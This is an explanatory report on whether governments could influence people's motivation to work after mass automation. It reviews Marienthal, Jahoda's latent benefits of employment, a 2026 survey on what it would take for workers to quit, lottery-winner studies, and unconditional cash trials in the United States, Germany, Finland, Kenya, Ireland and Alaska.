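# Can governments shape the motivation to work after mass automation? What the evidence shows

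## What does it mean to shape work motivation, and what does work give people besides pay?

Work motivation is the wish to work, whether for pay, from duty, for status or for the work itself. Governments influence it mostly through money, by taxing wages, paying benefits to people without jobs and setting conditions on those benefits. These tools work because most adults need an income and get it by working. Mass automation, in which machines do most paid work more cheaply than people, would change that. If governments then shared out enough of the proceeds for everyone to live on, they would have to decide whether they still wanted people to work, and whether they could still influence people's motivation to do so.

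No country has been through mass automation, so the evidence comes from partial cases: lottery winners, people in cash experiments, retirees, citizens of oil-rich states and the long-term unemployed. Researchers who study these groups measure three different things that are easy to confuse. Participation is whether a person does paid or organised unpaid work, and for how many hours. Work motivation is whether the person wants to do such work. Sense of purpose is a person's own report that their life or daily activity has aim and worth, which surveys measure with rating scales.

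A policy can change whether people work without changing how much they want to. Around 1930, Austria paid unemployment relief only to people who did no paid work. *Marienthal* (1933), a study of one Austrian village by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, lists some of the people who lost their relief under this rule: one had helped to fell trees for firewood, another had delivered milk and taken some home to the children, and a third had earned small change playing a mouth organ. The rule gave people a strong reason to refuse or hide such jobs, but no reason to want work any less. The book reports that whenever there was a chance to earn, someone in the village still jumped at it. The rule probably also had little effect on anyone's sense of purpose compared with the loss of the factory where most of them had worked.

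Purpose and income can also move in opposite directions. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu notes that people in richer countries report more satisfaction with their lives, but fewer of them find that life has meaning or purpose. This is a correlation, and Marinescu does not claim that wealth reduces purpose. Still, it is a reason not to infer people's sense of purpose from their income or life satisfaction.

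### Marienthal after the factory closed

Marienthal was a village of 1,486 people, about an hour from Vienna, that had grown up around a textile mill. The mill shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Two years later, 367 of the 478 families had no one working, and they lived on roughly a quarter of normal wages. A team of psychologists spent about 120 working days there in the winter and spring of 1931–32. They did not want to be just onlookers, so they handed out clothes, ran a free medical clinic and taught a course in pattern design. They took notes while they did this.

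When people in Marienthal lost their jobs, they slowed down, although political activists of the time had expected unemployment to cause revolt. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though it had dropped its lending charge. The main Social Democratic newspaper lost 60 per cent of its subscribers in three years, despite offering the unemployed a special price of four groschen. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27 per cent. Poverty alone therefore cannot explain these declines.

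The men lost their sense of time, and the researchers called their leisure "a tragic gift". The researchers watched the main street from a hidden window and counted how often people stopped as they walked. Of 68 men, 39 stopped three times or more, compared with 3 of 32 women. Eighty-eight of a hundred men wore no watch. When asked to account for a day hour by hour, the men could name only a handful of events, and one accounted for the late morning by saying that "in the meantime midday comes around".

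The women's days kept their structure because they still had households to run. Jahoda and colleagues describe them as unpaid rather than unemployed. Most had once done the same housework on top of an eight-hour shift, so the closure left them with less work, yet nearly all of those who told their life stories wanted to return to the factory. Many said this was not only for the wages, but also because they missed the company and the change of scene.

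The team judged 23 per cent of families "unbroken", meaning that they still made plans and looked for work, 70 per cent "resigned" and 7 per cent "broken". These moods followed income closely. Unbroken families had 34 schillings a month for each adult (with women and children counted as fractions), resigned families 30, families in despair 25 and apathetic families 19. The main difficulty in applying Marienthal to a rich, automated society is that its people lost work and income together, and the village had no group of idle people with plenty of money for comparison. The most energetic villagers had probably left as well, since sixty people had emigrated, 47 of them under forty. Looking back in 1971, Lazarsfeld called parts of the method "very naive" and doubted the sampling. The study is strong evidence that losing work and most of one's income can demoralise a community, but weak evidence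 on how much of the damage came from losing work alone.

### What a job supplies

Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. In it, employment has a manifest function, earning a living, and five latent functions, or latent benefits, that nobody designed and that meet lasting psychological needs: time structure, activity, social contact, shared purpose and status. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled 106 studies to test the theory.

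The table gives their results. The third column is the gap between employed and unemployed people in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A gap of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The last column shows how strongly each benefit is linked to mental health when the other five are held constant.

| Benefit | What a job supplies | Gap, employed over unemployed | Link with mental health |
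|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Freedom from financial strain | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Shared purpose | A feeling of being useful to others | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | A fixed rhythm to the day, week and year | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Status | Respect from other people | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | Regular company outside the family | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Activity | Outside goals that get a person moving | 0.51 | 0.03 |

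Unemployed people lack all six, which together account for 19 per cent of the variation in mental health. Pay has the strongest link to mental health, which counts against Jahoda's later view that modern welfare states had made losing income much less distressing. These figures are correlations, however, and part of the link may arise because poor mental health can lead people to lose their jobs.

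Jahoda also held that nothing else supplies these benefits as reliably as employment does. The evidence for this is mixed. Retired people lacked the latent benefits about as much as the unemployed did, except for status, where they were only slightly below employed people. Homemakers did not differ significantly from people with jobs. Paul and colleagues suggest that many homemakers are on leave from a job and still draw status and purpose from it. That may be right, but there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The women in Marienthal kept their sense of time without an employer because other people depended on them at fixed hours, though they missed the social contact. Obligations of any kind may therefore supply time structure, while social contact requires a place where people meet.

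Jahoda doubted that people could get the same things from hobbies or clubs, because she thought they tend towards idleness unless someone else sets them goals. In her view, people go to work for the wage and get the other benefits without seeking them. If she was right, people who no longer needed a wage could lose all five benefits without deciding to give them up. The evidence from the Marienthal library fits her view, but its readers were poor and worried as well as idle. One woman told the researchers that she read less because "we have other problems these days".

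Paul and Batinic, in *The need for work*, surveyed 998 Germans and found that even unskilled manual workers had more access to the latent benefits than people without jobs. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, sorted 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India by what they value most in a job. Pay and benefits came first for 26 per cent, the work itself for a third, the community around it for 23 per cent and recognition for 17 per cent. These shares were much the same for rich and poor and across occupations. Google DeepMind, an AI company where Jacobs also works, supported the survey. Jacobs concludes that a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions, may be necessary after a large AI shock to jobs but still not be enough.

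### Terms for measuring a change in work

Economists usually start from the opposite assumption. Their basic models treat work as a cost, which the wage makes up for. In the simplest version a person's weekly income is

income = *w* × *h* + *N*

where *w* is pay per hour, *h* is hours worked and *N* is money that arrives whether or not the person works. The income effect is the change in *h* when *N* goes up and *w* stays the same. Take someone who earns $20 an hour for 40 hours, or $800 a week, and who starts to receive another $200 with no conditions. An extra hour still brings in $20, but the person needs it less. If they cut back to 35 hours, they take home $900 in all, and the income effect is minus five hours. The Austrian relief rule worked differently. It took away the whole payment at the first hour of paid work, so a small job could leave a family poorer than no job.

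Having more money also tends to raise a person's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they choose to work. A work amenity, a non-monetary benefit that the worker values, lowers it. For example, good colleagues are an amenity to someone who would take a pay cut to keep them. Jahoda's benefits count as amenities only to the extent that workers notice them, and she called them latent because they are easy to overlook.

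How a fall in work is spread across people also matters. Suppose a hundred people work 40 hours each, and a cash payment cuts their total from 4,000 hours to 3,600. Ten people may have quit, or all hundred may have gone down to 36 hours. Total hours fall by 10 per cent in both cases, but the ten who quit would lose their colleagues and their timetable, while people on shorter weeks would gain a free half-day and keep nearly everything else.

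Randomised trials come up repeatedly in this field. Researchers use chance to decide who gets a programme and who does not, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck. If a later gap between them is larger than luck would plausibly produce, it is the effect of the programme.

When a whole town or country gets a programme, nobody inside it is left to compare, so researchers can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of similar places whose past followed the same course. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2023) compared Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian town that began a job guarantee pilot in 2020, with a weighted mix of seven other municipalities, in which Ebreichsdorf made up 49 per cent and Zeillern 20 per cent.

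### Where automation stands, and how far the evidence reaches

AI does a growing share of paid work in late 2026, but mass unemployment has not arrived. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). Hiring was weak. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported, and revisions subtracted another 78,000 jobs from the previous two months. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it helps to check the share of all adults with a job, which was 59.3 per cent in the official figures collected in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). These figures don't show how much of the weakness comes from AI, but joblessness is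 far below the level in Marienthal, where three families in four had nobody at work.

Today's evidence therefore comes from conditions that differ from those after mass automation in three ways: payments were temporary, the few recipients lived among many people who worked, and employers still wanted labour.

Participants in most cash experiments know that the payments will end after a few years. Someone who quits a job during a three-year trial has to find another one afterwards, with a gap in their work history, so the trial may understate how many people would leave work for good. It may also overstate that number, since people may take time off while the payments last. Slow changes are even harder to detect. In Marienthal, the theatre club put on four productions in 1929, the year the village's factory closed, and ten in 1930, once the panic had passed. The researchers studied the village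 about two years after the closure and admitted that they could not tell how long what they saw would last.

A person who stops working while the neighbours carry on has nobody to spend weekdays with and may feel some shame. If everyone stopped, both problems might ease, but people would also lose the motivation that comes from seeing others work. Jahoda and colleagues thought that a closed village where everyone was unemployed might cope better than unemployed people scattered across a city, and that unemployed people might despair at a higher income if others around them still had jobs. They had no partly unemployed town to compare, so they could not check either guess.

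The demand for labour may matter most. In a cash trial, people who want to work can usually find an employer, so their motivation shows up as participation. Under mass automation they might not find one. One man in Marienthal sent off 130 job applications in his first year without work and got no replies. By the time of the study he had stopped applying and worried about the postage. His village had lost nearly all demand for its labour, and nearly everyone in it was in the same position. In both respects it is closer to mass automation than any cash trial is. But neither setting combines a secure income with a general lack of demand for labour, because the villagers were poor and cash-trial recipients live in an economy that still runs on human work.

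## Would people keep working if they did not need the money?

Some people would keep working with a secure income even if no government encouraged it. How many is uncertain, because people's survey answers differ from what they do when they get the money. In a 2026 survey, about three in four workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. Most lottery winners, however, keep working, though a little less than before.

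### What workers say they would do

Jacobs, who sorted workers by what they value in a job, also asked 7,106 of them what it would take to make them quit. The first offer was a guaranteed income of 60 per cent of their current salary, with health cover, pension and paid leave preserved. Each time a worker refused, the offer rose by ten percentage points, up to 120 per cent. A slight majority had accepted by the time the offer reached 80 per cent of salary. About 65 per cent had accepted by 90 per cent of salary, and about 75 per cent by full salary. One in five refused every offer.

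Workers would get this money only if they quit, so the offers test how much they like the job itself. Take someone who earns $50,000 a year. At the 100 per cent offer they would have $50,000 whether they worked or not, so money drops out of the decision. If they accept 80 per cent, they give up $10,000 a year to be free of the job. If they refuse 120 per cent, they give up $10,000 a year to keep it. Jacobs's model, in words, is

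lowest acceptable guarantee = salary + (value of the job besides pay − value of life without the job)

with both values in the bracket measured in money. For about three quarters of workers the bracket is zero or negative, which means that they would rather have the time. This seems to clash with Jacobs's finding that most workers care most about something other than pay. But someone can think of their colleagues as the best part of the job and still prefer a free day to a day with them.

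Jacobs's method also makes pay look less important than it may be. Workers rated eight features of a job on a four-point scale, and about a third of those Jacobs classified gave their top score to more than one kind of feature. Jacobs grouped these workers under whichever of their top-scoring kinds fewer workers rated that highly. This put many people who rated pay as highly as anything else in another group.

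| What the worker values most | Share of workers | Median guarantee needed to quit | Refused even 120% | Would volunteer or care for family | Would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself | 33% | 90% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Recognition | 17% | 70% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

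The last two columns come from a separate question about what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. Respondents could pick several activities, and 79 per cent of the workers who care most about pay picked some form of rest, hobby or travel. Workers who care most about recognition would leave for the least money, yet they are the most likely to want another job or their own business. Many of them seem to want a different job, with a guaranteed income to fall back on. The share of workers who would stop working altogether is therefore probably lower than the 75 per cent who would quit at full salary.

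### How far to trust the answers

The average payment workers would need to quit depends on what is assumed about those who refused every offer. Workers who accepted an offer asked for 76 per cent of salary on average. The offers stopped at 120 per cent, so nobody knows what the others would have taken. If they would all have quit for 130 per cent, the average for the whole workforce is 87 per cent. If they would all have needed double their salary, it is about 101 per cent. The median is 80 per cent in both cases, because it depends only on the worker in the middle.

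Leaving out the refusers also understates the difference between groups, because it removes 23 per cent of the people who value the work itself but only 14 per cent of those who value pay. Without the refusers, people who value the work itself ask for 1.85 percentage points more of their salary than people who value pay, after adjusting for factors such as income, occupation and age. On a salary of $60,000, that is $1,110 a year. Counting the refusers as accepting 120 per cent, an offer they had turned down, raises the gap to 4.6 points, or about $2,750.

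The bottom of the scale has the opposite error. The lowest offer was 60 per cent of salary, so a worker who would have quit for 30 per cent counts as 60 per cent. At least half of those in the recognition group who accepted any offer took that first one, so the least they would have accepted could be much lower.

Some people may refuse a guarantee tied to today's salary because they expect a pay rise, but this probably doesn't explain most refusals. If it did, young workers should ask for the most, but Jacobs finds that workers under 30 ask for the least. Refusal rates are also nearly the same for people with low and high incomes.

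The Indian results need more caution because Jacobs could reach only people who were online there, and 77 per cent of them were graduates. Of the Indian respondents, 29 per cent refused every offer, compared with 16 to 18 per cent in each of the other three countries. Without India, the overall share who refused would be about 17 per cent.

The larger problem is that nobody had to act on their answer. Jacobs suspects that people may therefore exaggerate their attachment to work. They might equally exaggerate how readily they would quit, and the lottery studies suggest that this is the more common mistake.

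### Work values and politics

Jacobs also uses the model to offer a reason why welfare payments have not stopped workers hurt by automation from turning to populist parties. Fully replacing a lost salary compensates workers who cared only about pay, but those who cared about the work or the company still have a grievance.

The survey supports part of this. Workers who care most about pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, and in Britain, where Jacobs asked extra questions, they were also the furthest left on economic policy. But their pessimism increased less with the harm they expected AI to do to jobs in their own industry. For each standard deviation of expected harm, pessimism was 0.41 standard deviations higher among these workers, compared with 0.48 to 0.54 in the other three groups. Both measures come from similar questions about AI, so part of the link may reflect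 a general tendency to give gloomy or cheerful answers.

The voting results do not fit the theory. People in all four groups were about equally likely to say they would vote for right-wing or populist parties. Among people who value the work itself, those who expected AI to harm their industry were less likely to say so. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that a threat to meaningful work, by itself, pushes people towards populists.

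### What lottery winners do

Lotteries resemble randomised trials because chance decides who wins how much. But people who buy more tickets win more often and may differ in other ways, so researchers compare people who had similar chances but won different amounts.

Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, studied winners of a Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. The lottery paid its major prizes in yearly instalments over 20 years, so winning was much like receiving a guaranteed income. The median prize was about $32,000 a year, more than twice what the average winner had earned the year before. For each dollar of yearly prize, winners earned about 11 cents less from work. At the median prize, that is roughly $3,500 a year, about a quarter of the average winner's earlier pay.

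Forty-three winners received far more, averaging $160,000 a year, about nine times their previous earnings. The share of them with any earnings fell from 70 per cent in the year before the win to 33 per cent six years after it. Some of that fall was due to ageing, as the share also fell from 69 to 57 per cent among people who had won only small sums. The prize therefore probably led about a quarter of the group to stop working, while a third still had some earnings. The group is very small, fewer than half of the people contacted answered the survey, and those with larger prizes were less likely to do so.

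*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) avoided the problem of missing replies by linking lottery records to Sweden's population registers. It followed about 200,000 players aged 21 to 64. A prize of one million kronor (about $140,000), nearly six times the median yearly disposable income in 2000, cut yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 per cent. The average working week shrank by 1.3 hours, and about two winners in a hundred stopped working. Earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for more than ten years.

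Most of the Swedish response came from people who kept working but worked less. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation, and their income from self-employment fell by 7.7 per cent. This is a reason to doubt the many people in Jacobs's survey who said they would use a basic income to start a business or find other paid work. Some winners received monthly payments for 10 to 50 years instead of a lump sum, and they cut back about as much as the others. The size of a government payment may therefore matter more than whether it comes monthly or all at once.

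The response is larger in the United States. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used administrative records of lottery winners and found that an extra dollar of unearned income cut a household's earnings by about 50 cents, cut taxes on those earnings by 10 cents and raised spending by 60 cents. A dollar, less 50 cents of pay, plus 10 cents of tax saved, equals the 60-cent rise in spending, so the extra dollar is one that the household spends in that period rather than saves.

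The three studies measure the fall in earnings against different amounts, so their headline figures are hard to compare without a rough conversion. Spread over 30 years at 2 per cent interest, the Swedish prize is worth about 45,000 kronor a year, and a fall of 11,000 kronor in earnings is about a quarter of that. For each extra dollar of prize money a year, earnings fall by about 11 cents in Massachusetts, 25 cents in Sweden and 50 cents in the national US data. The national US figure includes partners' earnings, which accounts for some of the difference. In Sweden, including the fall in spouses' earnings made the total 23 per cent larger.

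If these responses stayed in proportion to the size of the income, an unconditional income equal to a person's whole salary would reduce work by between a tenth and a half. A reduction of half would be a big change for any economy, but it is still well short of three quarters of workers leaving their jobs.

Winning a large lottery prize also seems to make people more satisfied with their lives. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They found that the increase in satisfaction had not faded after a decade, though the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. Most Swedish winners of working age had kept their jobs, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would feel with plenty of money and no work.

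### Why winners work more than survey answers suggest

People can keep a lottery prize, or the cash from a guaranteed income pilot, while they work, but they would not receive Jacobs's guarantee unless they stopped. A worker who earns $50,000 and wins $50,000 a year has $100,000 if they stay in their job and $50,000 if they leave. Under Jacobs's offer of full salary, they would have $50,000 either way. Lottery winners still earn their full wage for each hour of work, so many may be working for the money even though they need it less. Their behaviour shows only the income effect, while Jacobs's offer also removes the financial reward for working.

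Jacobs's respondents also had to choose between their whole job and no job. Someone who wants a four-day week may accept the offer because it is the only way to get more free time. The Swedish winners could ask for shorter hours. Cesarini and colleagues roughly estimate that people who stopped work altogether account for only about 40 per cent of the fall in earnings.

People also overestimate how much they would cut back on work after winning a lottery, so differences in the offer cannot explain everything. Cesarini and colleagues compare their results for Swedish lottery winners with a 2008 survey by Kimball and Shapiro, which asked people what they would do after a hypothetical win. The survey answers implied that people would give up 37 cents of lifetime earnings for each dollar won, while the Swedish winners gave up about 8 cents. The two groups were not the same, but only a very large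 difference between them could produce that gap. People may find it easier to imagine the first month off than the tenth year, or may realize only after winning that they would miss their job.

Which evidence is the better guide to mass automation depends on whether wages stay high. If they did, the lottery studies would be the better guide, since people could add their pay to a basic income. If machines did most work so cheaply that human labour earned very little, Jacobs's offer of full salary would be the closer comparison, because a job would add almost nothing to a generous basic income. About a quarter of workers said they would stay in their job on those terms. Some evidence suggests that people act on such preferences, since refugees in one job experiment chose to work without pay, but none of the lottery studies can test whether they do.

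### Winners live among people who still work

Economists like to study lottery wins partly because each one changes one person's circumstances without affecting the rest of the economy. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, researchers need this kind of change to separate the effect of money from the effects of prices and preferences. The main obstacle to applying the results to a basic income is that a basic income would reach everyone at once.

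People might cut back by more than lottery winners do if their friends and partners could afford to stop too. Lotteries could also understate the effect because the prize goes to only one partner. In the Swedish data, married winners cut their earnings by nearly twice as much as their spouses did, even though both could benefit from the money. A basic income would go to both partners in their own names, so both may respond more as winners do.

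How much winners cut back on work also depends on their age. The Swedish players were 49 on average and had built their careers, skills and habits while they needed a wage. In the model that Cesarini and colleagues fitted to their data, someone who wins at 20 gives up about 17 cents of after-tax earnings over a lifetime for each dollar won, compared with 4 cents for someone who wins at 60. Even a 20-year-old winner grew up expecting to need to earn a living. Nobody knows how many people would train for a career, or look for a first job, if they had never expected to need one.

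If many people cut their hours at once in today's economy, employers short of staff would have to raise wages, which would bring some of those people back. Under mass automation, employers could use machines to fill the gap instead.

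## What do unconditional payments do to work and purpose?

Lottery winners chose to play, and they tend to earn more than the people a government would be likely to pay first. Cash trials avoid these problems by giving regular, unconditional payments to randomly chosen people on low or modest incomes, while a control group gets little or nothing. In two of the most thorough recent trials, one American and one German, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, but the effects on well-being differed much more. American recipients felt better for about a year, while German recipients still felt more satisfied with their lives, and felt more purpose, 18 months after the payments stopped.

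### $1,000 a month in Illinois and Texas

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in northern Illinois and north central Texas. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, and 58 per cent had a job when they joined. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them and $50 a month to the other 2,000. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent. The trial is known as the OpenResearch study, after the organisation that ran it.

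The payments reduced the share of recipients in work by 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. In the control group, 63 per cent had a job. For each dollar paid out, the recipient's own income from other sources fell by about 16 cents and the whole household's by about 28 cents. Partners cut their hours by roughly as much as recipients did. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the recipient's own income fell by $1,800 a year and the rest of the household's by about $1,700. It also found that partners were less likely to be promoted or move to a better job, though other household members were more likely to be in education or training.

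The estimated fall in employment has doubled since the study first appeared. Vivalt and colleagues put it at 2.0 percentage points in July 2024, 3.9 in another version and 4.1 in the January 2026 revision. The result depends heavily on the source of the data. Surveys alone show a fall of 2.3 points, while employers' reports to state agencies show 6.6. The preferred estimate uses the employers' reports where researchers could match them and surveys for most of the rest. The employers' reports leave out much gig and contract work, so they would exaggerate the fall if recipients had moved into such jobs, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that they had.

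Most of the reduction came from people having no job, whereas most Swedish lottery winners who cut back kept working but for fewer hours. Low-paid American jobs may not let workers choose shorter hours. At the start of the trial, 44 per cent of the participants with jobs wanted more or fewer hours than they had. The average spell without a job lasted 7.8 months in the control group, and the payments lengthened it by 0.8 months.

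Supporters of cash payments often hope that people will use the time to find a better job, start a business or retrain. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality on an index of 35 measures, and could rule out an average pay rise of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to start one. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and the time they spent on childcare or self-improvement hardly changed. People in their twenties seem to have cut back on work the most, and some may have been studying, but the estimates for separate age groups are too uncertain to settle this.

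In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the control group and had more good feelings relative to bad ones. By the second year the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and by the end recipients scored slightly below the control group, a gap that could also be due to chance. Stress, mental health and food security followed a similar pattern. If the trial had stopped after a year, it would have seemed to improve well-being. Vivalt and colleagues compare the pattern to the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that people get used to better circumstances and return to their usual level of happiness. The scales they describe measure satisfaction and mood, not purpose.

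### €1,200 a month in Germany

The German trial was smaller and more generous. Mein Grundeinkommen, a charity that campaigns for a basic income, paid 107 people €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from June 2021. Another 1,580 people received only small fees for answering surveys. Everyone was aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, so the payment raised recipients' incomes by 46 to 110 per cent. About 94 per cent of them were already working.

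*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used social security records to follow most of these people and found almost no effect on employment. The share in work fell by 4.5 percentage points among recipients and by 4.2 in the control group. With so few recipients, the study can rule out only effects larger than about five points in either direction. Some recipients seem to have moved from full-time to part-time jobs, slightly more were in training or education, and their working week fell by 1.3 hours, but all three results could be due to chance.

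Recipients did not become choosier about pay either. On average, they said they would take a new job for €2,424 a month after tax, compared with €2,497 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also sent fewer job applications. This is surprising, since an unconditional income should make it easier to leave a bad job, and the researchers had expected more people to change jobs.

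When recipients work slightly less, the government collects less tax and social insurance. Bernhard and colleagues estimate this loss at about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5 per cent of the payment, on top of the payment itself. The estimate is rough, and the data are consistent with anything from a 19 per cent loss to a 3 per cent gain. In the American trial the loss was only about 4 cents per dollar, although recipients there cut back at least as much. The American loss was smaller because low-paid Americans pay little tax on their earnings, while German social insurance alone takes around 40 per cent, split between worker and employer.

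Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, surveyed the same people every six months during the trial, and again 6 and 18 months after the last payment. Compared with the control group, recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, their mental health by 0.31 and their sense of purpose by 0.25. These are small to medium effects by the usual convention. On an index that combines all three, 91 per cent of the gain remained after the payments ended.

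The result for purpose is less secure than the other two. Recipients started with a slightly lower sense of purpose than the control group, and a group that starts low by chance tends to rise anyway. Because Bohmann and colleagues measure how much each group changed, this would make the payments look more effective than they were. When the researchers compare the two groups' levels instead, the effect is only weakly significant. About half of the measured gain also comes from a decline in the control group, whose members may have been disappointed to miss out. Bohmann and colleagues doubt that disappointment explains the decline, partly because the control group's mental health did not worsen. The gap in purpose was also at least as large 18 months after the last payment, when most disappointment should have passed.

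The German recipients saved more than a third of the money and gave away 7 to 8 per cent of it. They spent more on travel, spent an extra 1.3 hours a week with friends and felt more in control of their lives. Their satisfaction with their income faded as they got used to it, but their satisfaction with their work rose in the second half of the trial. Saving about €450 more a month for three years adds up to roughly €16,000, and many recipients probably still had some of it when the researchers asked again 18 months later. These savings, as well as new habits and friendships, may help explain the lasting gains.

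### Why the American and German results differ

| | Illinois and Texas | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients and control group | 1,000 and 2,000 | 107 and 1,580 |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
| Household at the start | Three people on average | One person |
| In work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Effect on share in work | −4.1 points | −0.3 points |
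| Effect on weekly hours | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Effect on well-being | Gain in the first year only | Gain throughout and for at least 18 months after |

Chance could easily explain the 3.8-point gap between the two employment estimates, because the German sample was small. Hours fell by the same amount in both trials. But the gap in well-being is too large to dismiss as chance. A companion paper on the American trial rules out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the German gain.

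Bohmann and colleagues attribute most of this to household size. Split evenly among three people, $1,000 is about $333 each, and the recipient may have to negotiate over how to spend it. A German living alone could decide how to use the full €1,200. Household size could explain why the Americans gained less, but it is a weaker explanation for why their gains faded, since sharing the money should have reduced the first year's benefits too. There is also little sign that the money caused trouble at home. Rhodes and colleagues found limited changes in who made decisions and some evidence that recipients trusted their partners more.

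The Americans did not gain more from the payments than the Germans, although they were poorer and 22 per cent of them were single mothers. This is surprising if extra money matters most to people who have least. But the Americans had many urgent uses for the money and, on average, saved hardly anything. The Germans had nearly universal health insurance, stronger protection at work and some savings already, so they could use the payment to build a reserve. A reserve plausibly does more for lasting well-being than extra spending, though neither trial tested this directly.

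The trials also attracted different people. More than two million Germans applied to join a widely publicised basic income experiment, and about half of those selected already supported the idea. Most of the Americans answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. German recipients may have wanted to prove that people on a basic income keep working. Bohmann and colleagues reply that recipients' answers about work match official records, and that recipients ended up no more supportive of basic income than the control group. This is good evidence that they answered honestly, but some may still have worked harder because they knew what the experiment was about.

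Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that the Americans lost some of the latent benefits of work when they worked less. This can explain very little of the gap, because only about four in a hundred recipients were out of work because of the payments. Even if each of them had lost one standard deviation of well-being, the average would have fallen by only 0.04 standard deviations.

Predictability cannot explain the difference, since both groups knew they would get a fixed monthly sum for three years. The pandemic is not a convincing explanation either. The American payments began in November 2020 and the German ones seven months later, so COVID disrupted the early part of both trials. Extra cash may have been especially welcome then, which could explain the Americans' good first year, but in that case the Germans' early gains should have faded too.

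### Finland, Kenya, Ireland and Alaska

Finland's experiment made taking a job pay much better while leaving most recipients' incomes about the same. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of a basic unemployment benefit of similar size, and let them keep it if they found a job. Verho and colleagues (2022) found no effect on employment in the first year. In the second year recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but by then the government had tightened the benefit rules for other unemployed people, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the basic income. These results suggest that something other than the fear of losing benefits kept many unemployed Finns from working. In a survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, though fewer than a quarter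 of the people contacted replied.

In a much longer trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. Adults in other villages received the same daily amount for two years, or a single payment of about $500. After roughly two years, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that recipients worked no less overall, but that many had moved from wage labour, mostly on farms, into small businesses of their own. People who expected 12 years of payments expanded their businesses more than those who expected two, although both groups had received the same amount by then. During the pandemic, recipients reported slightly less hunger and depression than people in villages without payments. In such poor villages a small income can pay for stock or tools, so these results are weak evidence of how people in rich countries would respond.

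From 2022, Ireland paid €325 a week to about 2,000 artists and other creative workers, drawn at random from eligible applicants. Official evaluations found that they spent more time on their art and earned less from other jobs. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review by an American campaign group, describes a similar result in New York, where artists with a guaranteed income spent nearly four hours a week more on their art than other artists. These recipients were already motivated, and the payment let them do more of the work they cared about. The trials cannot show how many people outside the arts also have work they would do more of if they had the money.

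Alaska comes closest to a permanent basic income in a rich country. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a small yearly dividend ($1,606 in 2019) from a fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found no effect on the share of people in work, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that when everyone has more to spend, local businesses need more staff, which could offset some people's wish to work less.

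Other researchers have found a larger response in Alaska. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, cite estimates by Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) which imply that a 10 per cent rise in income reduces work by up to 1.5 per cent for men and 1.8 per cent for married women. The two sets of results are closer than they look, because the dividend adds only 4 per cent to the income of a man with $40,000 a year. Their estimate for men implies that he would work about 0.6 per cent less, a change small enough to be hard to detect. Members of the Eastern Cherokee, a Native American tribe, receive a share of casino profits every year, and a 2010 study by Akee and colleagues found no effect on whether parents worked.

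### Two readings of the American pilots

American cities, charities and researchers started at least 122 guaranteed income pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid about $481 million to some 41,000 people. Two reviews published in 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about the pilots' effect on employment. The Economic Security Project, which funded two of the earliest pilots, concludes that cash strengthens employment. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, find an average effect close to zero, but a fall in employment in the largest pilots.

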